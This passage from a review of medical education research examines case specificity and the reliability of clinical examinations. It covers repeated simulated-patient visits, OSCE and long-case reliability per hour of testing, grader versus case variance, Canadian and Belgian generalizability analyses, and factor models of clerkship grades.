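Rethans and Saebu (1997), in *Do general practitioners act consistently in real practice*, sent simulated patients to general practitioners' ordinary surgeries in Trondheim, Norway. The doctors had agreed to such visits a year earlier, but did not know when the patients would come, how many there would be or what they would complain of. Two healthy women, aged 69 and 70, learned the same role, an elderly patient with angina (chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart). Each doctor saw one of them in March 1994 and the other about six weeks later. One doctor detected a simulated patient, which left 23 doctors and 46 consultations.

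After each visit, the actress recorded which items from an angina management guideline the doctor had covered. The doctors' average score changed by only 0.09 items between rounds, and they did not score consistently higher with one actress than with the other.

Individual doctors were much less stable. The standard deviation of the change in a doctor's score was 3.36 items, on an average of about 16, so about one doctor in twenty would be expected to differ by more than six items between two visits from medically the same patient. The change in consultation length had a standard deviation of nine minutes, although two unusually long visits, perhaps interrupted by telephone calls, inflated that figure. Rethans and Saebu found no difference between visits before and after lunch. When they discussed the results with other general practitioners, some said that real practice is like this and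 that a doctor works differently after a sleepless night.

The published figures suggest a correlation of roughly 0.5 between doctors' scores on the two visits. The middle half of the scores ran from 14 to 19 items with one actress and from 14 to 18 with the other, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 if the scores follow a bell curve. The change in score between visits had a standard deviation of 3.36, which implies an error of about 2.4 items in each visit. The correlation would then be 1 − 2.4²/3.3². With 23 doctors, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75.

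Even 0.5 is far above 0.12, and Rethans and Saebu cite other studies with still higher correlations. When medical students and specialists met the same problem twice, their scores correlated at 0.60. For students who repeated a station of a practical examination, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88. If the correlation is 0.60 for the same case and 0.20 for different cases, the subtraction in the previous section attributes 20% of the variance to general differences between clinicians, 40% to lasting clinician-by-case differences and 40% to the occasion and other error. Uneven knowledge could therefore still be an important part of the explanation.

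Rethans and Saebu called the earlier results ambiguous and gave a reason to distrust the high correlations. Examinees know they are being tested, and can easily recognise a patient they have met before and repeat what they did, which would raise the correlation. The type of score probably matters too, since a count of sixteen or so actions is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong diagnosis. A physician can also ask much the same questions on two occasions and reach different diagnoses. But scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the four scores in the 1985 experiment were unstable.

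### Changing the circumstances on purpose

Repeating a case shows how much results vary when the medical content stays the same, but not why they vary. Some researchers have looked for the cause by deliberately changing the circumstances of the case, which tests context specificity directly.

An experiment by Hatala, Norman and Brooks, which Norman describes in his review, used electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Half the residents first studied a heart attack tracing from a 55-year-old banker, and the other half studied one from an 80-year-old woman. Later everyone read a tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different condition, a block in one of the heart's conducting pathways. The patient's age and job were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but accuracy was 23% among residents who had seen the banker with a heart attack and 46% among the others.

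The researchers chose ambiguous tracings with two probable diagnoses, so the effect is probably smaller on clearer ones. Still, the experiment shows how a physician could be inconsistent on the same disease, because incidental details can determine which earlier patient comes to mind. This also makes content and context harder to separate, since the misleading memory is itself part of the physician's clinical experience.

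How a case is presented can matter just as much. Rencic, Schuwirth and colleagues (2020), in *A situated cognition model for clinical reasoning performance assessment*, cite an experiment by Nendaz and colleagues in which 64 people received a complete written description of a patient, while 91 received only the main complaint and had to ask for everything else. Students diagnosed 36% of the cases correctly with the full description and 10% without it, compared with 81% and 47% for residents and 100% and 59% for general internists.

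Rencic and colleagues argue that a theory based on knowledge alone cannot explain this gap, because both versions needed the same knowledge. This is doubtful, because knowing which facts are crucial is a large part of knowing a disease. Those who started from the complaint gathered more information than the written description contained, but many missed the crucial facts. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the two formats test different things than that circumstances have an effect.

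In a study by Schuwirth and colleagues, the same people answered the same case twice, first in their own words and then from a list of options. The list improved diagnostic accuracy on about 14% of the questions, mostly hard ones, and worsened it on about 6%, mostly easy ones. It affected physicians less than students.

Steven Durning and colleagues studied distractions that occur in a clinic, such as a patient who speaks little English or a shortage of time. According to Rencic and colleagues, including Durning, these distractions lowered physicians' scores on a write-up after the encounter. But Konopasky and colleagues, also including Durning, described the earlier work in this tradition as exploratory, with few participants and no control group that saw the same case without distractions.

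Their own experiment added that control. They filmed one patient with unstable angina and one with new diabetes, each in a plain version and a version with distractions, keeping the symptoms, gestures and findings identical. In the distracting angina film, the patient told a rambling history and suggested a wrong diagnosis. In the distracting diabetes film, the patient spoke limited English and questioned the physician's credentials. Each of 39 internal medicine physicians, some still in training and some with over twenty years in practice, watched the plain film of one disease and the distracting film of the other.

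After each film the physicians wrote on a form what else they would ask and examine, what problems the patient had, which diagnoses were possible, which was most likely and what evidence supported it. The researchers used a key to score each answer zero, one or two points, then converted the points to percentages. They also asked the physicians to rate the mental effort of completing the form from 1 to 10, because they suspected that distractions overload working memory.

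| Average score | Plain film | Film with distractions |
|---|---|---|
| Angina: all six questions | 77% | 55% |
| Angina: most likely diagnosis | 85% | 50% |
| Angina: supporting evidence | 88% | 44% |
| Diabetes: most likely diagnosis | 78% | 74% |
| Diabetes: supporting evidence | 89% | 81% |

In the angina case, distractions lowered scores on five of the six questions by statistically significant amounts, and years of experience did not reduce the effect. In the diabetes case, none of the differences was significant, and the overall scores were practically the same. The physicians did not report significantly more effort with distractions in either case, so the experiment does not support the idea that distractions overloaded their memory.

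Konopasky and colleagues offer several explanations for the null result in diabetes. The study had slightly too few participants to detect even a large effect reliably. The distractions in the diabetes film may have been weaker, or diabetes may be easier to recognise through them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each disease had its own distractions. A patient's wrong suggestion also differs from limited English because it gives physicians a specific wrong answer, which some of them may have accepted.

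This result also falls short of showing case specificity. If a rambling patient lowers every physician's score by 22 points, the case is only harder, which belongs in V(case) and leaves the ranking unchanged. Circumstances produce case specificity only if they hurt some physicians more than others, or if different physicians meet different circumstances, as they do in practice and on repeat visits. The angina scores are consistent with unequal harm, since the standard deviation between physicians on supporting evidence was 12 points with the plain film and 26 with distractions. But each physician saw only one angina film, so the experiment can't show who would have done well without the distractions. The electrocardiogram experiment is closer to case specificity because the harm depended on which patient a resident had seen before.

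If circumstances do cause diagnostic errors, teaching physicians to notice those circumstances might help. Konopasky, Durning and colleagues tested this with another group of 39 physicians in *Challenges in mitigating context specificity in clinical reasoning*. Each physician examined an actor with unstable angina who suggested that the trouble was acid reflux. Beforehand, 20 of them took a computer course of about 20 minutes on distracting circumstances and diagnostic error. After the encounter, these 20 also watched their own recording and thought aloud about it before filling in the form.

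The trained group scored slightly higher on all four measures, for example 85% against 80% on the most likely diagnosis, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison was weak because it had too few participants to detect a medium-sized effect, the control group was older and contained all the surgeons and family physicians, and the trained group had extra time to reconsider the case. The untrained physicians' 80% is much closer to the 85% for the plain angina film than to the 50% for the distracting one, even though this patient also proposed a wrong diagnosis. A live patient and a different mix of physicians may account for that, or the rambling history may have lowered scores on the film more than the wrong suggestion did. The suggestion did not mislead most of the untrained physicians, so the training had little to correct.

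## How many cases a reliable examination needs

Whatever its cause, case specificity means that an examination board must observe each candidate with many patients, which is practical only if each encounter is short. Medical examinations moved from one long case to many short ones, but at first mainly because examiners wanted objective marking.

### From one patient to a circuit of stations

According to Rangiah (2026) in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, examiners relied on unstructured oral questioning and the long case for much of the twentieth century. In a long case, the candidate examined one real patient, presented the findings and answered questions about them. The first examination of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, in 1916, gave each candidate two short cases and one long case that lasted an hour and twenty minutes, according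 to Tsichlis and Del Re. In the early 1970s, examiners still used short cases mostly to cover specialties that the long case had left out, according to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*.

Patient management problems, the paper simulations that the Michigan State researchers also used, were meant to test how a candidate handled a whole case without a patient. The version that the American Board of Internal Medicine used to certify specialists opened with the history and examination findings. The candidate then worked through three to six linked problems, choosing tests and treatments from 30 to 60 options. A committee had given each option a weight, typically from +10 for an essential step to −12 for a dangerous one, and the score was the sum of the weights of the chosen options.

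Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985) analysed three years of these examinations in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*. In 1981, sixteen simulated cases (patient management problems) took six hours and had a reliability of 0.75, while 84 multiple-choice questions took 2.8 hours and had a reliability of 0.82. These figures imply an average correlation of 0.16 between two cases and 0.05 between two questions. A single case was therefore a much better guide to the candidate than a single question, but it took as long as eleven questions.

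After correcting for unreliability, Norcini and colleagues found correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between the simulations and the multiple-choice questions, although defenders of the simulations held that they tested problem-solving as well as knowledge. In 1980 the multiple-choice questions alone had a reliability of 0.92, and the whole examination, with six more hours of simulations, had a reliability of 0.91. Norcini's group allowed that better measures of competence might give a different result. Use of the simulations has since declined, and Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019) give two further reasons in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*: experts often disagreed about the right answers, and experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors.

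The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of timed stations, dates from the 1970s. It kept the live encounter but shortened it, and usually put a different examiner at each station. In the Korean examination, each station lasted 12 minutes. Seven had an actor as the patient, and at the eighth students performed a procedure on a manikin. Each student met eight problems in 96 minutes, not much longer than the 1916 candidates spent on one.

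### Reliability for each hour of testing

Formats with such different cases are hard to compare case by case, so *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compares them by testing time. The table gives most of its estimates. Figures in brackets are from a slide in *It is time to let learning drive assessment in PBL* (van der Vleuten, 2018), and are given only where they differ from the 2005 estimates by more than 0.01.

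| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 (0.87) | 0.93 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 (0.67) | 0.82 (0.80) | 0.90 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 (0.92) |
| Short observed encounters with real patients | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
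| Actors visiting practices undetected | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.82 (0.86) | 0.86 (0.93) |

The one-hour figure determines the rest of each row. With hours in place of cases, the projection formula from the first section becomes

reliability of k hours = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the reliability of one hour. For patient management problems r is 0.36, so two hours give 0.72/1.36 = 0.53, four hours give 1.44/2.08 = 0.69 and eight hours give 2.88/3.52 = 0.82, as in the table.

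For four hours of multiple choice, the formula gives 2.48/2.86 = 0.87, but the paper prints 0.93. The printed figure must be a mistake, since it would mean that doubling the test to eight hours did not improve reliability. The later slide has 0.87, as does the original analysis by Norcini's group for the 1981 questions. The paper's row for oral examinations also looks like a mistake, because after the first hour it repeats the OSCE figures exactly.

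Boards often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for an important examination. By the formula, multiple-choice questions need about two and a half hours to reach it, an OSCE needs nearly three and a half, and patient management problems need about seven, or 19 cases.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn readers not to take the table too strictly, because each row rests on a single study and the studies had different designs. Other data support the warning. The row for patient management problems matches the 1982 examination, the most reliable of the three years that Norcini's group analysed. The 1980 data would put four hours at 0.63 instead of 0.69. The long-case figure of 0.86 at four hours is more doubtful. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, cite a reliability of 0.38 for a 60-minute long case in the examination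 of the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, which projects to 0.71 at four hours.

OSCE coefficients vary as widely, from 0.4 to 0.85, with most between 0.5 and 0.6, according to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*. The same article mentions an examination for surgical residents that exceeded 0.8, but it needed 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each, which leaves little time to see how a resident thinks. Longer stations cost more. The Korean schools had cut their circuit from twelve stations to eight for lack of resources, and Park and colleagues calculated that increasing it to ten would take 32 more physician examiners and eight more actors.

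### Broad sampling or standardisation

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that the OSCE's reliability comes far more from broad sampling than from standardisation. Short stations let examiners see each candidate on many problems, and rotation means that no single patient or examiner decides the result. The OSCE's early supporters had instead credited its reliability to standardisation, because every candidate met the same actors and examiners ticked the same checklists.

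Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth show that less structured methods are about as reliable as the OSCE. An hour of oral examination has a reliability of 0.50 and an hour of long cases 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the OSCE, although examiners in the oral and long-case studies relied much more on their own judgement. The comparison may even underrate those two methods, because each candidate had a separate set of cases and differences in case difficulty therefore counted as error, whereas everyone in the OSCE study took the same stations. A short test is unreliable even when it is carefully standardised, but they conclude that "no method is inherently unreliable", provided that it samples widely enough.

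The table shows that a subjective examination can be reliable, but the methods differ in too many ways to show how much standardisation adds. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* reports a more direct comparison, in 59 candidates for the Australasian physicians' examination. One long case had a reliability of 0.36 in the examination itself and 0.22 as practice in the workplace, where examiners had less training and the procedure was less formal. By the formula, two practice cases would be as reliable as one examination case. If the formal conditions caused the difference, standardisation helped about as much as adding a second practice case would.

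### Graders against cases

Examiners can also introduce error, and boards have often responded to doubtful results by training them or adding more. Whether that helps depends on how much of the error comes from examiners rather than cases.

Solomon and Ferenchick (2002) measured both in *Sources of Measurement Error in an ECG Examination*. Third-year students at Michigan State wrote short answers about a series of electrocardiograms, and a teacher at each of six campuses marked the local students. To find out whether the teachers marked alike, seven of them graded the same answers by ten students to six tracings. The variance components were:

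| Source | Component |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.78 |
| Tracings (difficulty) | 0.61 |
| Graders (harshness) | 0.47 |
| Student by tracing | 2.40 |
| Tracing by grader | 0.22 |
| Student by grader | 0.00 |
| Student by tracing by grader, and error | 1.28 |

Solomon and Ferenchick concluded that case specificity affected scores much more than differences between graders did. The graders had disagreed mostly about how to treat plainly wrong statements, as opposed to missing ones, so the researchers clarified those instructions and repeated the study with eleven graders. The harshness component fell to 0.24, but the student-by-tracing component was 2.71, and the examination was hardly more reliable.

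"Dwarfed" is too strong for a single mark. All seven graders read the same written answers, so the 1.28 in the bottom row must also come from the graders, who judged particular answers differently or inconsistently. Including it, graders produce 34% of the variance and the student-by-tracing interaction 42%. The conclusion about reliability still holds, because adding tracings reduces both kinds of error, while adding graders reduces only grader error. If one teacher marks ten tracings for every student, the variance components give a generalizability coefficient of 0.68. Having seven teachers mark the same ten tracings raises it to 0.75, but having one teacher mark twenty raises it to 0.81.

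This calculation assumes that the same teacher marks everybody. If each campus has its own grader, a harsh one lowers the marks of all the local students, and adding tracings does not cancel this effect. The coefficient is then 0.48 for ten tracings and 0.54 for twenty. If each campus instead had its own ten teachers, each marking one tracing per student, the coefficient would be 0.64 for the same amount of marking as ten tracings with one grader. An OSCE gets this benefit by putting a different examiner at each station. With only ten students, all these variance components are rough estimates (the standard error of the student component is nearly as large as the component itself), so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact coefficients.

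The researchers had hoped that ten well-chosen tracings might be enough, because an examination covering all the important heart problems would be reliable if students differed mainly in which problems they could recognise. They tested this by giving 92 students two tracings of each of four problems and two normal tracings. A student who recognised one example of a problem was hardly more likely to recognise the other than to recognise a different problem, much as in the 1985 experiment with repeated simulated patients. The student-by-problem variance component was 0.03, compared with 3.35 for students and individual tracings of the same problem. The teachers had deliberately looked for classic examples, so unusual tracings are an unlikely explanation.

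*Content specificity and oral certification examinations* (Turnbull, Danoff and Norman, 1996) reports on Canada's 1992 oral examination for specialists in internal medicine. Examiners agreed acceptably with one another, but scores generalised poorly from the morning session to the afternoon, with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.47. Overall reliability was between 0.57 and 0.69, and sorting candidates into pass, borderline and fail lowered it further. The researchers presumed that content specificity was responsible, but their design could not rule out the simpler explanation that some candidates were more alert in the morning than in the afternoon.

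Hoffman and colleagues analysed an intensive-care examination in which each candidate examines two real patients, known as Hot Cases, for ten minutes each. A different pair of examiners questions the candidate after each case. Across 592 Hot Cases, the two examiners' scores for the same case correlated at 0.91, but a candidate's scores on the two cases correlated at only 0.30. Cases accounted for 63.4% of the variance in scores, candidates for 25% and examiners for 3.5%. The case figure combines difficulty with case specificity because candidates saw different patients. Some candidates called the allocation a "lucky dip". The examiners also discussed their scores before recording them, which probably inflated their agreement.

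The two Hot Cases together had a reliability of 0.42. Reaching 0.80 would take eleven cases with two examiners each, or twelve with one. Adding a second examiner therefore reduces the number of cases by only one, while nearly doubling the number of examiners needed. Only 35% of candidates who pass the written part pass both Hot Cases.

Ratings from hospital wards show the opposite pattern. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* (Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) analyzed end-of-shift ratings for a sample of 299 medical students in emergency medicine in Indiana. Three teachers had rated each student on two occasions. The teacher accounted for 59% of the variance, the student for 23%, and the occasion, which included whichever patients the student saw on that shift, for only 18%. One rating from one teacher has a reliability coefficient of 0.24. Ten ratings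 from the same teacher raise it to 0.29, while one rating from each of ten teachers raises it to 0.76.

Kreiter and colleagues conclude that case specificity does not explain why ward ratings agree so poorly, but that may go too far. A rating of a whole shift already averages over several patients, and a teacher who has formed an opinion of a student may simply repeat it the next time, which would hide any unevenness in the student's work. The 59% also combines differences in how harshly teachers rate with disagreements about particular students, which the data could not separate. The advice to ask each teacher for one rating at the end of their time with the student, and to collect ratings from as many teachers as possible, is better supported.

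## Two written examinations that split cases into their parts

An examiner who knows only that a clinician failed a gout case cannot tell whether she handled the whole case badly or got one question wrong. Two written examinations, one in Canada and one in Belgium, asked several questions about each case, so analysts could compare how much each clinician's performance varied between cases with how much it varied within a case.

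### Several questions about one patient

The Medical Council of Canada tests medical graduates with written cases. Each case describes a patient and asks only about the critical steps, or key features, in gathering information, making the diagnosis and managing the problem. For *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage, Page and Keane analysed three of these examinations, which 6,342 graduating students had taken. Each examination had about 35 cases, with one to four questions per case.

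In this design the items are nested within cases, which means that each question belongs to one case only. A question about which drug to give the man with gout has no counterpart in the chest pain case. (If examiners asked the same three questions about every patient, items and cases would be crossed.) The model from the first section then gains two terms:

score = grand mean + clinician + case + item within case + clinician-by-case + (clinician-by-item and error)

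Suppose the gout case has three questions: which test to order, what the diagnosis is and which drug to prescribe. If Ana does worse on all three than her general level and the questions' difficulty would predict, the shortfall is a clinician-by-case effect. If she orders the right test and recognises gout but prescribes the wrong drug, most of the shortfall is a clinician-by-item effect. The strong form of case specificity predicts a large clinician-by-case component, because a clinician should succeed or fail on the case as a whole.

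The clinician-by-case component averaged 0.0195 over the three examinations, and the clinician-by-item component averaged 0.1106, more than five times as much. The component for students was the smallest. Norman's group concluded that about 80% of the error variance came from differences in performance among items within cases.

That 80% is a share of the error, not of all the variance in scores, so it doesn't show how much error there was. Schauber and colleagues list the Canadian analysis among the studies in which 60 to 70% of the total variance remained unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, compare the 80% with their own 81.8% residual, but their figure is a share of total variance, and the physicians they studied were graders.

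Even as a share of error, the figure depends on what the analyst is scoring. Calculated from the two average components alone, the item share is 85%. In a total score, it falls to 79% with one and a half questions per case and 74% with two, because a total averages over more questions than cases.

### How many questions to ask about each patient

Norman's group also calculated how reliable the examination would be if the testing time stayed the same but the number of questions per case changed. The reliability coefficient was lowest (0.541) with one question per case and highest (0.579) with two or three.

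Even if questions are the main source of error, the test with the most questions is not necessarily the best. A second question about the same patient shares the clinician-by-case error of the first, so it adds less information than a question about a new patient would. But a new patient takes time to read about, so the best number of questions per case balances the information gained from new patients against the extra reading time.

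A rough calculation reproduces the published pattern. Suppose that reading a case takes as long as answering one question, and that the examination has time for 120 such steps. With one question per case there is room for 60 cases, and with two there is room for 40 cases and 80 questions. The coefficient is

V(clinician) / [V(clinician) + V(clinician-by-case)/cases + V(clinician-by-item)/questions]

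and setting V(clinician) at 0.00256 makes the one-question design match the published 0.541.

| Questions per case | Cases | Questions in all | Error from cases | Error from items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.00033 | 0.00184 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 0.00049 | 0.00138 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.00065 | 0.00123 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 0.00081 | 0.00115 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.00098 | 0.00111 | 0.552 |

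The reading time is a guess, and a different guess would change the best number of questions. But the close match with the published range suggests that the trade-off works roughly this way. The choice of design makes little difference, since the best beats the worst by less than 0.04. To reach 0.80, the two-question examination would have to be nearly three times as long.

*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to a format in which examinees judge how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, similarly recommends about three questions per case. It reports alphas above 0.75 for an hour-long test of 20 cases and 60 questions, and adds that examinees find tests with one question on each of many cases too demanding.

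The size of the item component does not justify adding questions while leaving the number of cases alone, though Park and colleagues inferred roughly this about the Korean practical examination. On its first day, the student-by-item component (which includes error) was 16 times the student-by-case component. But each student's total was averaged over 163 checklist items and only eight cases, so cases contributed more to its error (0.33) than items did (0.26).

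Doubling the checklists to 326 items in the same eight stations would raise the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.76, and spreading the original 163 items over 16 stations would raise it to 0.77. Longer checklists are much cheaper than extra stations, so Park and colleagues may still be right about what the schools could afford. They also acknowledge a limit to lengthening checklists. The case of a woman with a bruised eye had fewer key questions than a vaccination visit, and superfluous items would make the case less valid.

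### What is left of the case

Converting the components back into correlations makes them easier to compare with the early research. If V(clinician) is about 0.0026, two questions about the same patient should correlate at about 0.17, and two questions about different patients at about 0.02. A student who answers one question about the man with gout correctly is only slightly more likely than other students to answer the next one about him correctly.

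Much of what educators had called case specificity is therefore specific to individual questions. In the Michigan State studies, physicians worked through a whole case and gave a diagnosis, so researchers could not tell whether a physician had failed the case as a whole or only one decisive step in it.

The case still matters. The clinician-by-case component is small next to the clinician-by-item component, but by the same estimate it is seven or eight times the size of V(clinician), which the examination is meant to measure. An examiner who asked a hundred questions about a single patient would learn a lot about how well the student handles that patient but very little about the student's overall ability.

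The Canadian result is also compatible with the knowledge explanation, as long as knowledge comes in small pieces. Recognising gout takes different knowledge from choosing which drug to avoid in a gout patient with failing kidneys, and a student may have learned one and not the other. The unevenness would count against the explanation only if it appeared among questions that need the same knowledge.

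### Several patients within one topic

A Belgian examination came closer to testing that. In 2005 and 2006, general practice residents at the Université catholique de Louvain took a test of extended-matching items. Each topic has one list of possible answers and several short patient descriptions, and the examinee matches each patient to an answer. For back pain, the list might include ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine), osteoporosis, strained muscles and tuberculosis. The patients might include a 26-year-old man with morning stiffness and an inflamed eye, and a woman whose back began to hurt after another car hit hers from behind. Lists had 5 to 26 options, which leaves less room for lucky guesses than the usual four or five.

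The test had 159 items on 50 topics in four domains: the chest, the urogenital system, the joints and muscles, and the skin. Residents took it in two years, 127 in 2005 and 120 in 2006. They answered about 60% of the items correctly on average, and scores in 2005 ranged from 29% to 77%.

The researchers reasoned that if uneven knowledge of topics causes case specificity, each resident's performance should vary from topic to topic but be consistent within each one. A resident who knows about back pain should do well on most patients with back pain. The clinician-by-topic component should then be larger than the clinician-by-item component.

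They found the opposite. The clinician-by-item component accounted for around two-thirds of the total variance, and the residents themselves for only 2.6% in 2005 and 2.5% in 2006. Yet the generalizability coefficient was 0.80 in 2005 and 0.79 in 2006, which is respectable. The formula shows how both can be true:

coefficient = V(clinician) / [V(clinician) + V(clinician-by-domain)/4 + V(clinician-by-topic)/50 + V(clinician-by-item)/159]

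In 2005 the three interactions were about 0.65%, 4.8% and 65.1% of the total variance, values that follow from the published coefficient and error shares. (The remaining 27% or so was difficulty, which affects everyone equally.) With the counts in place, the coefficient is

2.64 / (2.64 + 0.65/4 + 4.8/50 + 65.1/159) = 2.64 / (2.64 + 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.41) = 0.80

The item component is nearly 25 times as large as the resident component, but averaging over 159 items reduces it to 0.41, well below the 2.64 for residents. Dividing by such different numbers also changes the relative importance of the interactions.

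| Source of error | Share of total variance, 2005 | Share of error in the total score, 2005 | Share of error in the total score, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician-by-domain | 0.65% | 24% | 20% |
| Clinician-by-topic | 4.8% | 14% | 18% |
| Clinician-by-item, with error | 65.1% | 61% | 62% |

Domains accounted for less than 1% of the variance but a fifth to a quarter of the error, because there were only four of them. A resident who happens to be weak on skin disease is at a disadvantage on a quarter of the test, however many skin questions it includes.

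The researchers then projected the reliability of other 120-item tests with the same four domains. One had two topics per domain and 15 items per topic, while another had 15 topics per domain and two items per topic. The table's figures for both use the average of the two years' components, with a clinician component of 2.57.

| Error term | 8 topics of 15 items | 60 topics of 2 items |
|---|---|---|
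| Domains | 0.58/4 = 0.146 | 0.58/4 = 0.146 |
| Topics | 5.26/8 = 0.658 | 5.26/60 = 0.088 |
| Items | 64.8/120 = 0.540 | 64.8/120 = 0.540 |
| Total error | 1.344 | 0.774 |
| Coefficient | 0.657 | 0.769 |

Both versions have 120 items, so redistributing the items does not reduce the item term, which is the largest source of error. Only the topic term changes, falling to less than a seventh of its size when the number of topics rises from 8 to 60. An examiner therefore needs to know which divisors can change, as well as which components contribute the most error.

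The Belgian advice to use many topics with few items each seems to conflict with the Canadian advice to ask two or three questions per case, because the two projections held different things constant. The Belgian researchers fixed the number of items, in which case one item per topic is always best. The Canadian group fixed the testing time, so a test that makes examinees read something new before every question has room for fewer questions. The Belgian researchers had no data on reading times and accepted that adding topics would lengthen the test.

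### Two kinds of item

The word "item" means different things in the two examinations. In the Canadian examination, an item is one question about a patient, and the items grouped with it are different questions about the same patient, perhaps about treatment instead of diagnosis. In the Belgian examination, an item is a small case with its own patient, and the items grouped with it have the same question and list of answers but different patients.

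The Canadian figures therefore show that students perform unevenly on questions about one patient, and the Belgian figures show that residents perform unevenly across patients within one topic. The Belgian components imply a correlation of about 0.11 between two items from the same topic and about 0.04 between two items from different topics in the same domain. A resident's correct answer about one back pain patient only slightly helps predict their answer about another.

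The Belgian researchers concluded that knowledge of the topic matters less than the response to the individual patient. That conclusion depends on how much knowledge the patients in a topic share. Back pain has many causes, and the man with the inflamed eye and the woman in the car accident have different conditions. A resident could know one condition well and the other hardly at all, and the analysis would count the difference as clinician-by-item. The 1985 experiment and the study of paired electrocardiograms at Michigan State were stricter tests because they repeated the same disease or the same heart problem. Both still found inconsistent performance, which makes the Belgian conclusion more plausible than the Belgian data alone would.

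Topics also mattered, since residents differed more in which topics they were good at than in how good they were overall. The resident-by-topic component was about twice the resident component.

The researchers suggested that performance varied between items because a resident might recognise one patient as similar to someone seen on the wards but have to work out the next one step by step, with more or less success each time. The residents had completed 18 months of clerkships and at least nine months of general practice, so they had many past patients to draw on. But the test recorded only their answers, so it cannot show how they reached them.

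### Chance at the level of the item

In both examinations the clinician-by-item term is also the residual, so it includes measurement error, and Kreiter and Bergus's objection to case specificity applies especially strongly to it. The Canadian figure of 0.1106 and the Belgian figure of 65% are therefore upper limits on how much clinicians' strengths really vary from question to question.

The true figures could be far lower. In the Belgian test, residents accounted for about 2.6% of the variance, difficulty for 27% and all the interactions together for 71%. Schauber and colleagues got almost exactly the same shares from simulated examinees who had no special strengths.

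The difference is that the Belgian 71% includes nearly 6% for topics and domains. Lucky guesses on separate questions are independent, so they would not make a resident consistently better on one topic than on another. The components for topics, and for cases in the Canadian examination, are therefore better evidence that clinicians' ability is uneven than the much larger item components are. Chance can still contribute to these smaller components, because a student who overlooks one line of a patient's history may get every question about that patient wrong, and might have noticed the line on another day.

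A small test that repeated its questions gives a rough idea of how much of the student-by-item component is stable. In *Development and validation of immediate self-feedback very short answer questions*, 94 pre-clinical medical students answered ten questions about cardiovascular drugs on two occasions. The stable student-by-item component was 11% of the variance, and the residual was 55%. A single sitting could not have separated the two, and would have given a student-by-item component of about 66%, almost the same as the Belgian figure, with only a sixth of it stable.

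If a sixth of the item component were also stable in the two larger examinations, the Belgian figure would drop from 65% to about 11%. That is still twice the clinician-by-topic component, so the Belgian conclusion would hold, but by a smaller margin. The Canadian figure would drop from 0.1106 to about 0.018, slightly below the clinician-by-case component of 0.0195, and lasting differences between students would depend about as much on the case as on the question. Ten drug questions are weak evidence for this adjustment. The students may also have learned from the feedback after the first attempt, which would make their answers look less stable than they were.

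## Whether any general clinical skill remains

Differences between residents made up only 2.6% of the variance in the Belgian test, but they were enough to give it a respectable reliability. Something must help the stronger residents on more than one question. It could be a general reasoning skill like the one the Michigan State researchers had looked for, or simply wider reading. In three studies published in 2007 and 2008, researchers fitted rival models to the same scores to find out how much of clinical performance is general.

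### Fitting rival models to one set of scores

The statistical method is confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved quantity, such as an ability, that the analyst assumes affects several scores. The analyst specifies which factors affect which scores, calculates the correlations this would produce, and compares them with the observed ones.

Suppose a single general ability underlies students' grades in medicine, surgery, paediatrics and psychiatry. Each grade's loading is its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between two grades should be the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.6 for medicine, 0.5 for surgery, 0.4 for paediatrics and 0.3 for psychiatry, medicine and surgery should correlate at 0.30, and paediatrics and psychiatry at 0.12.

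If medicine and surgery actually correlate at 0.50, the analyst can raise their loadings, but that also raises their predicted correlations with the other two subjects. If no set of loadings comes close to matching all the correlations, one general ability is not enough to explain them. If each subject required a separate, unrelated ability, every correlation should be zero. A mixed model allows for both a general ability and specific ones.

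A mixed model always fits the data at least as well as the simpler models, because each of them is the mixed model with some terms set to zero. Schauber and colleagues note that complex models also fit quirks of a data set that will not recur in the next one. Analysts therefore use measures of fit that penalise extra terms. Even so, the sizes of a mixed model's general and specific parts are more informative than the fact that it fitted best.

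### Grades in ten clerkships

A 2007 study by Wimmers and colleagues analysed medical students' final grades from clerkships in ten disciplines. *Summary and Conclusions*, the last chapter of Wimmers's thesis *Developing Clinical Competence*, describes the study. The correlations between disciplines were low to moderate. They were too high to be explained by ten unrelated abilities, but a single ability could not explain their pattern. A mixed model, with a general ability and discipline-specific ones, fitted best.

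Wimmers and his co-authors then added a measure of preclinical knowledge, the basic science that students learn before they reach the wards. The better of two further models linked this knowledge directly to each clerkship grade, separately from the general ability. The general ability was therefore not just preclinical knowledge. Preclinical knowledge was a weak predictor of clerkship grades, with an average correlation of 0.19 (range 0.07 to 0.33), and its influence seemed to fade in later clerkships.

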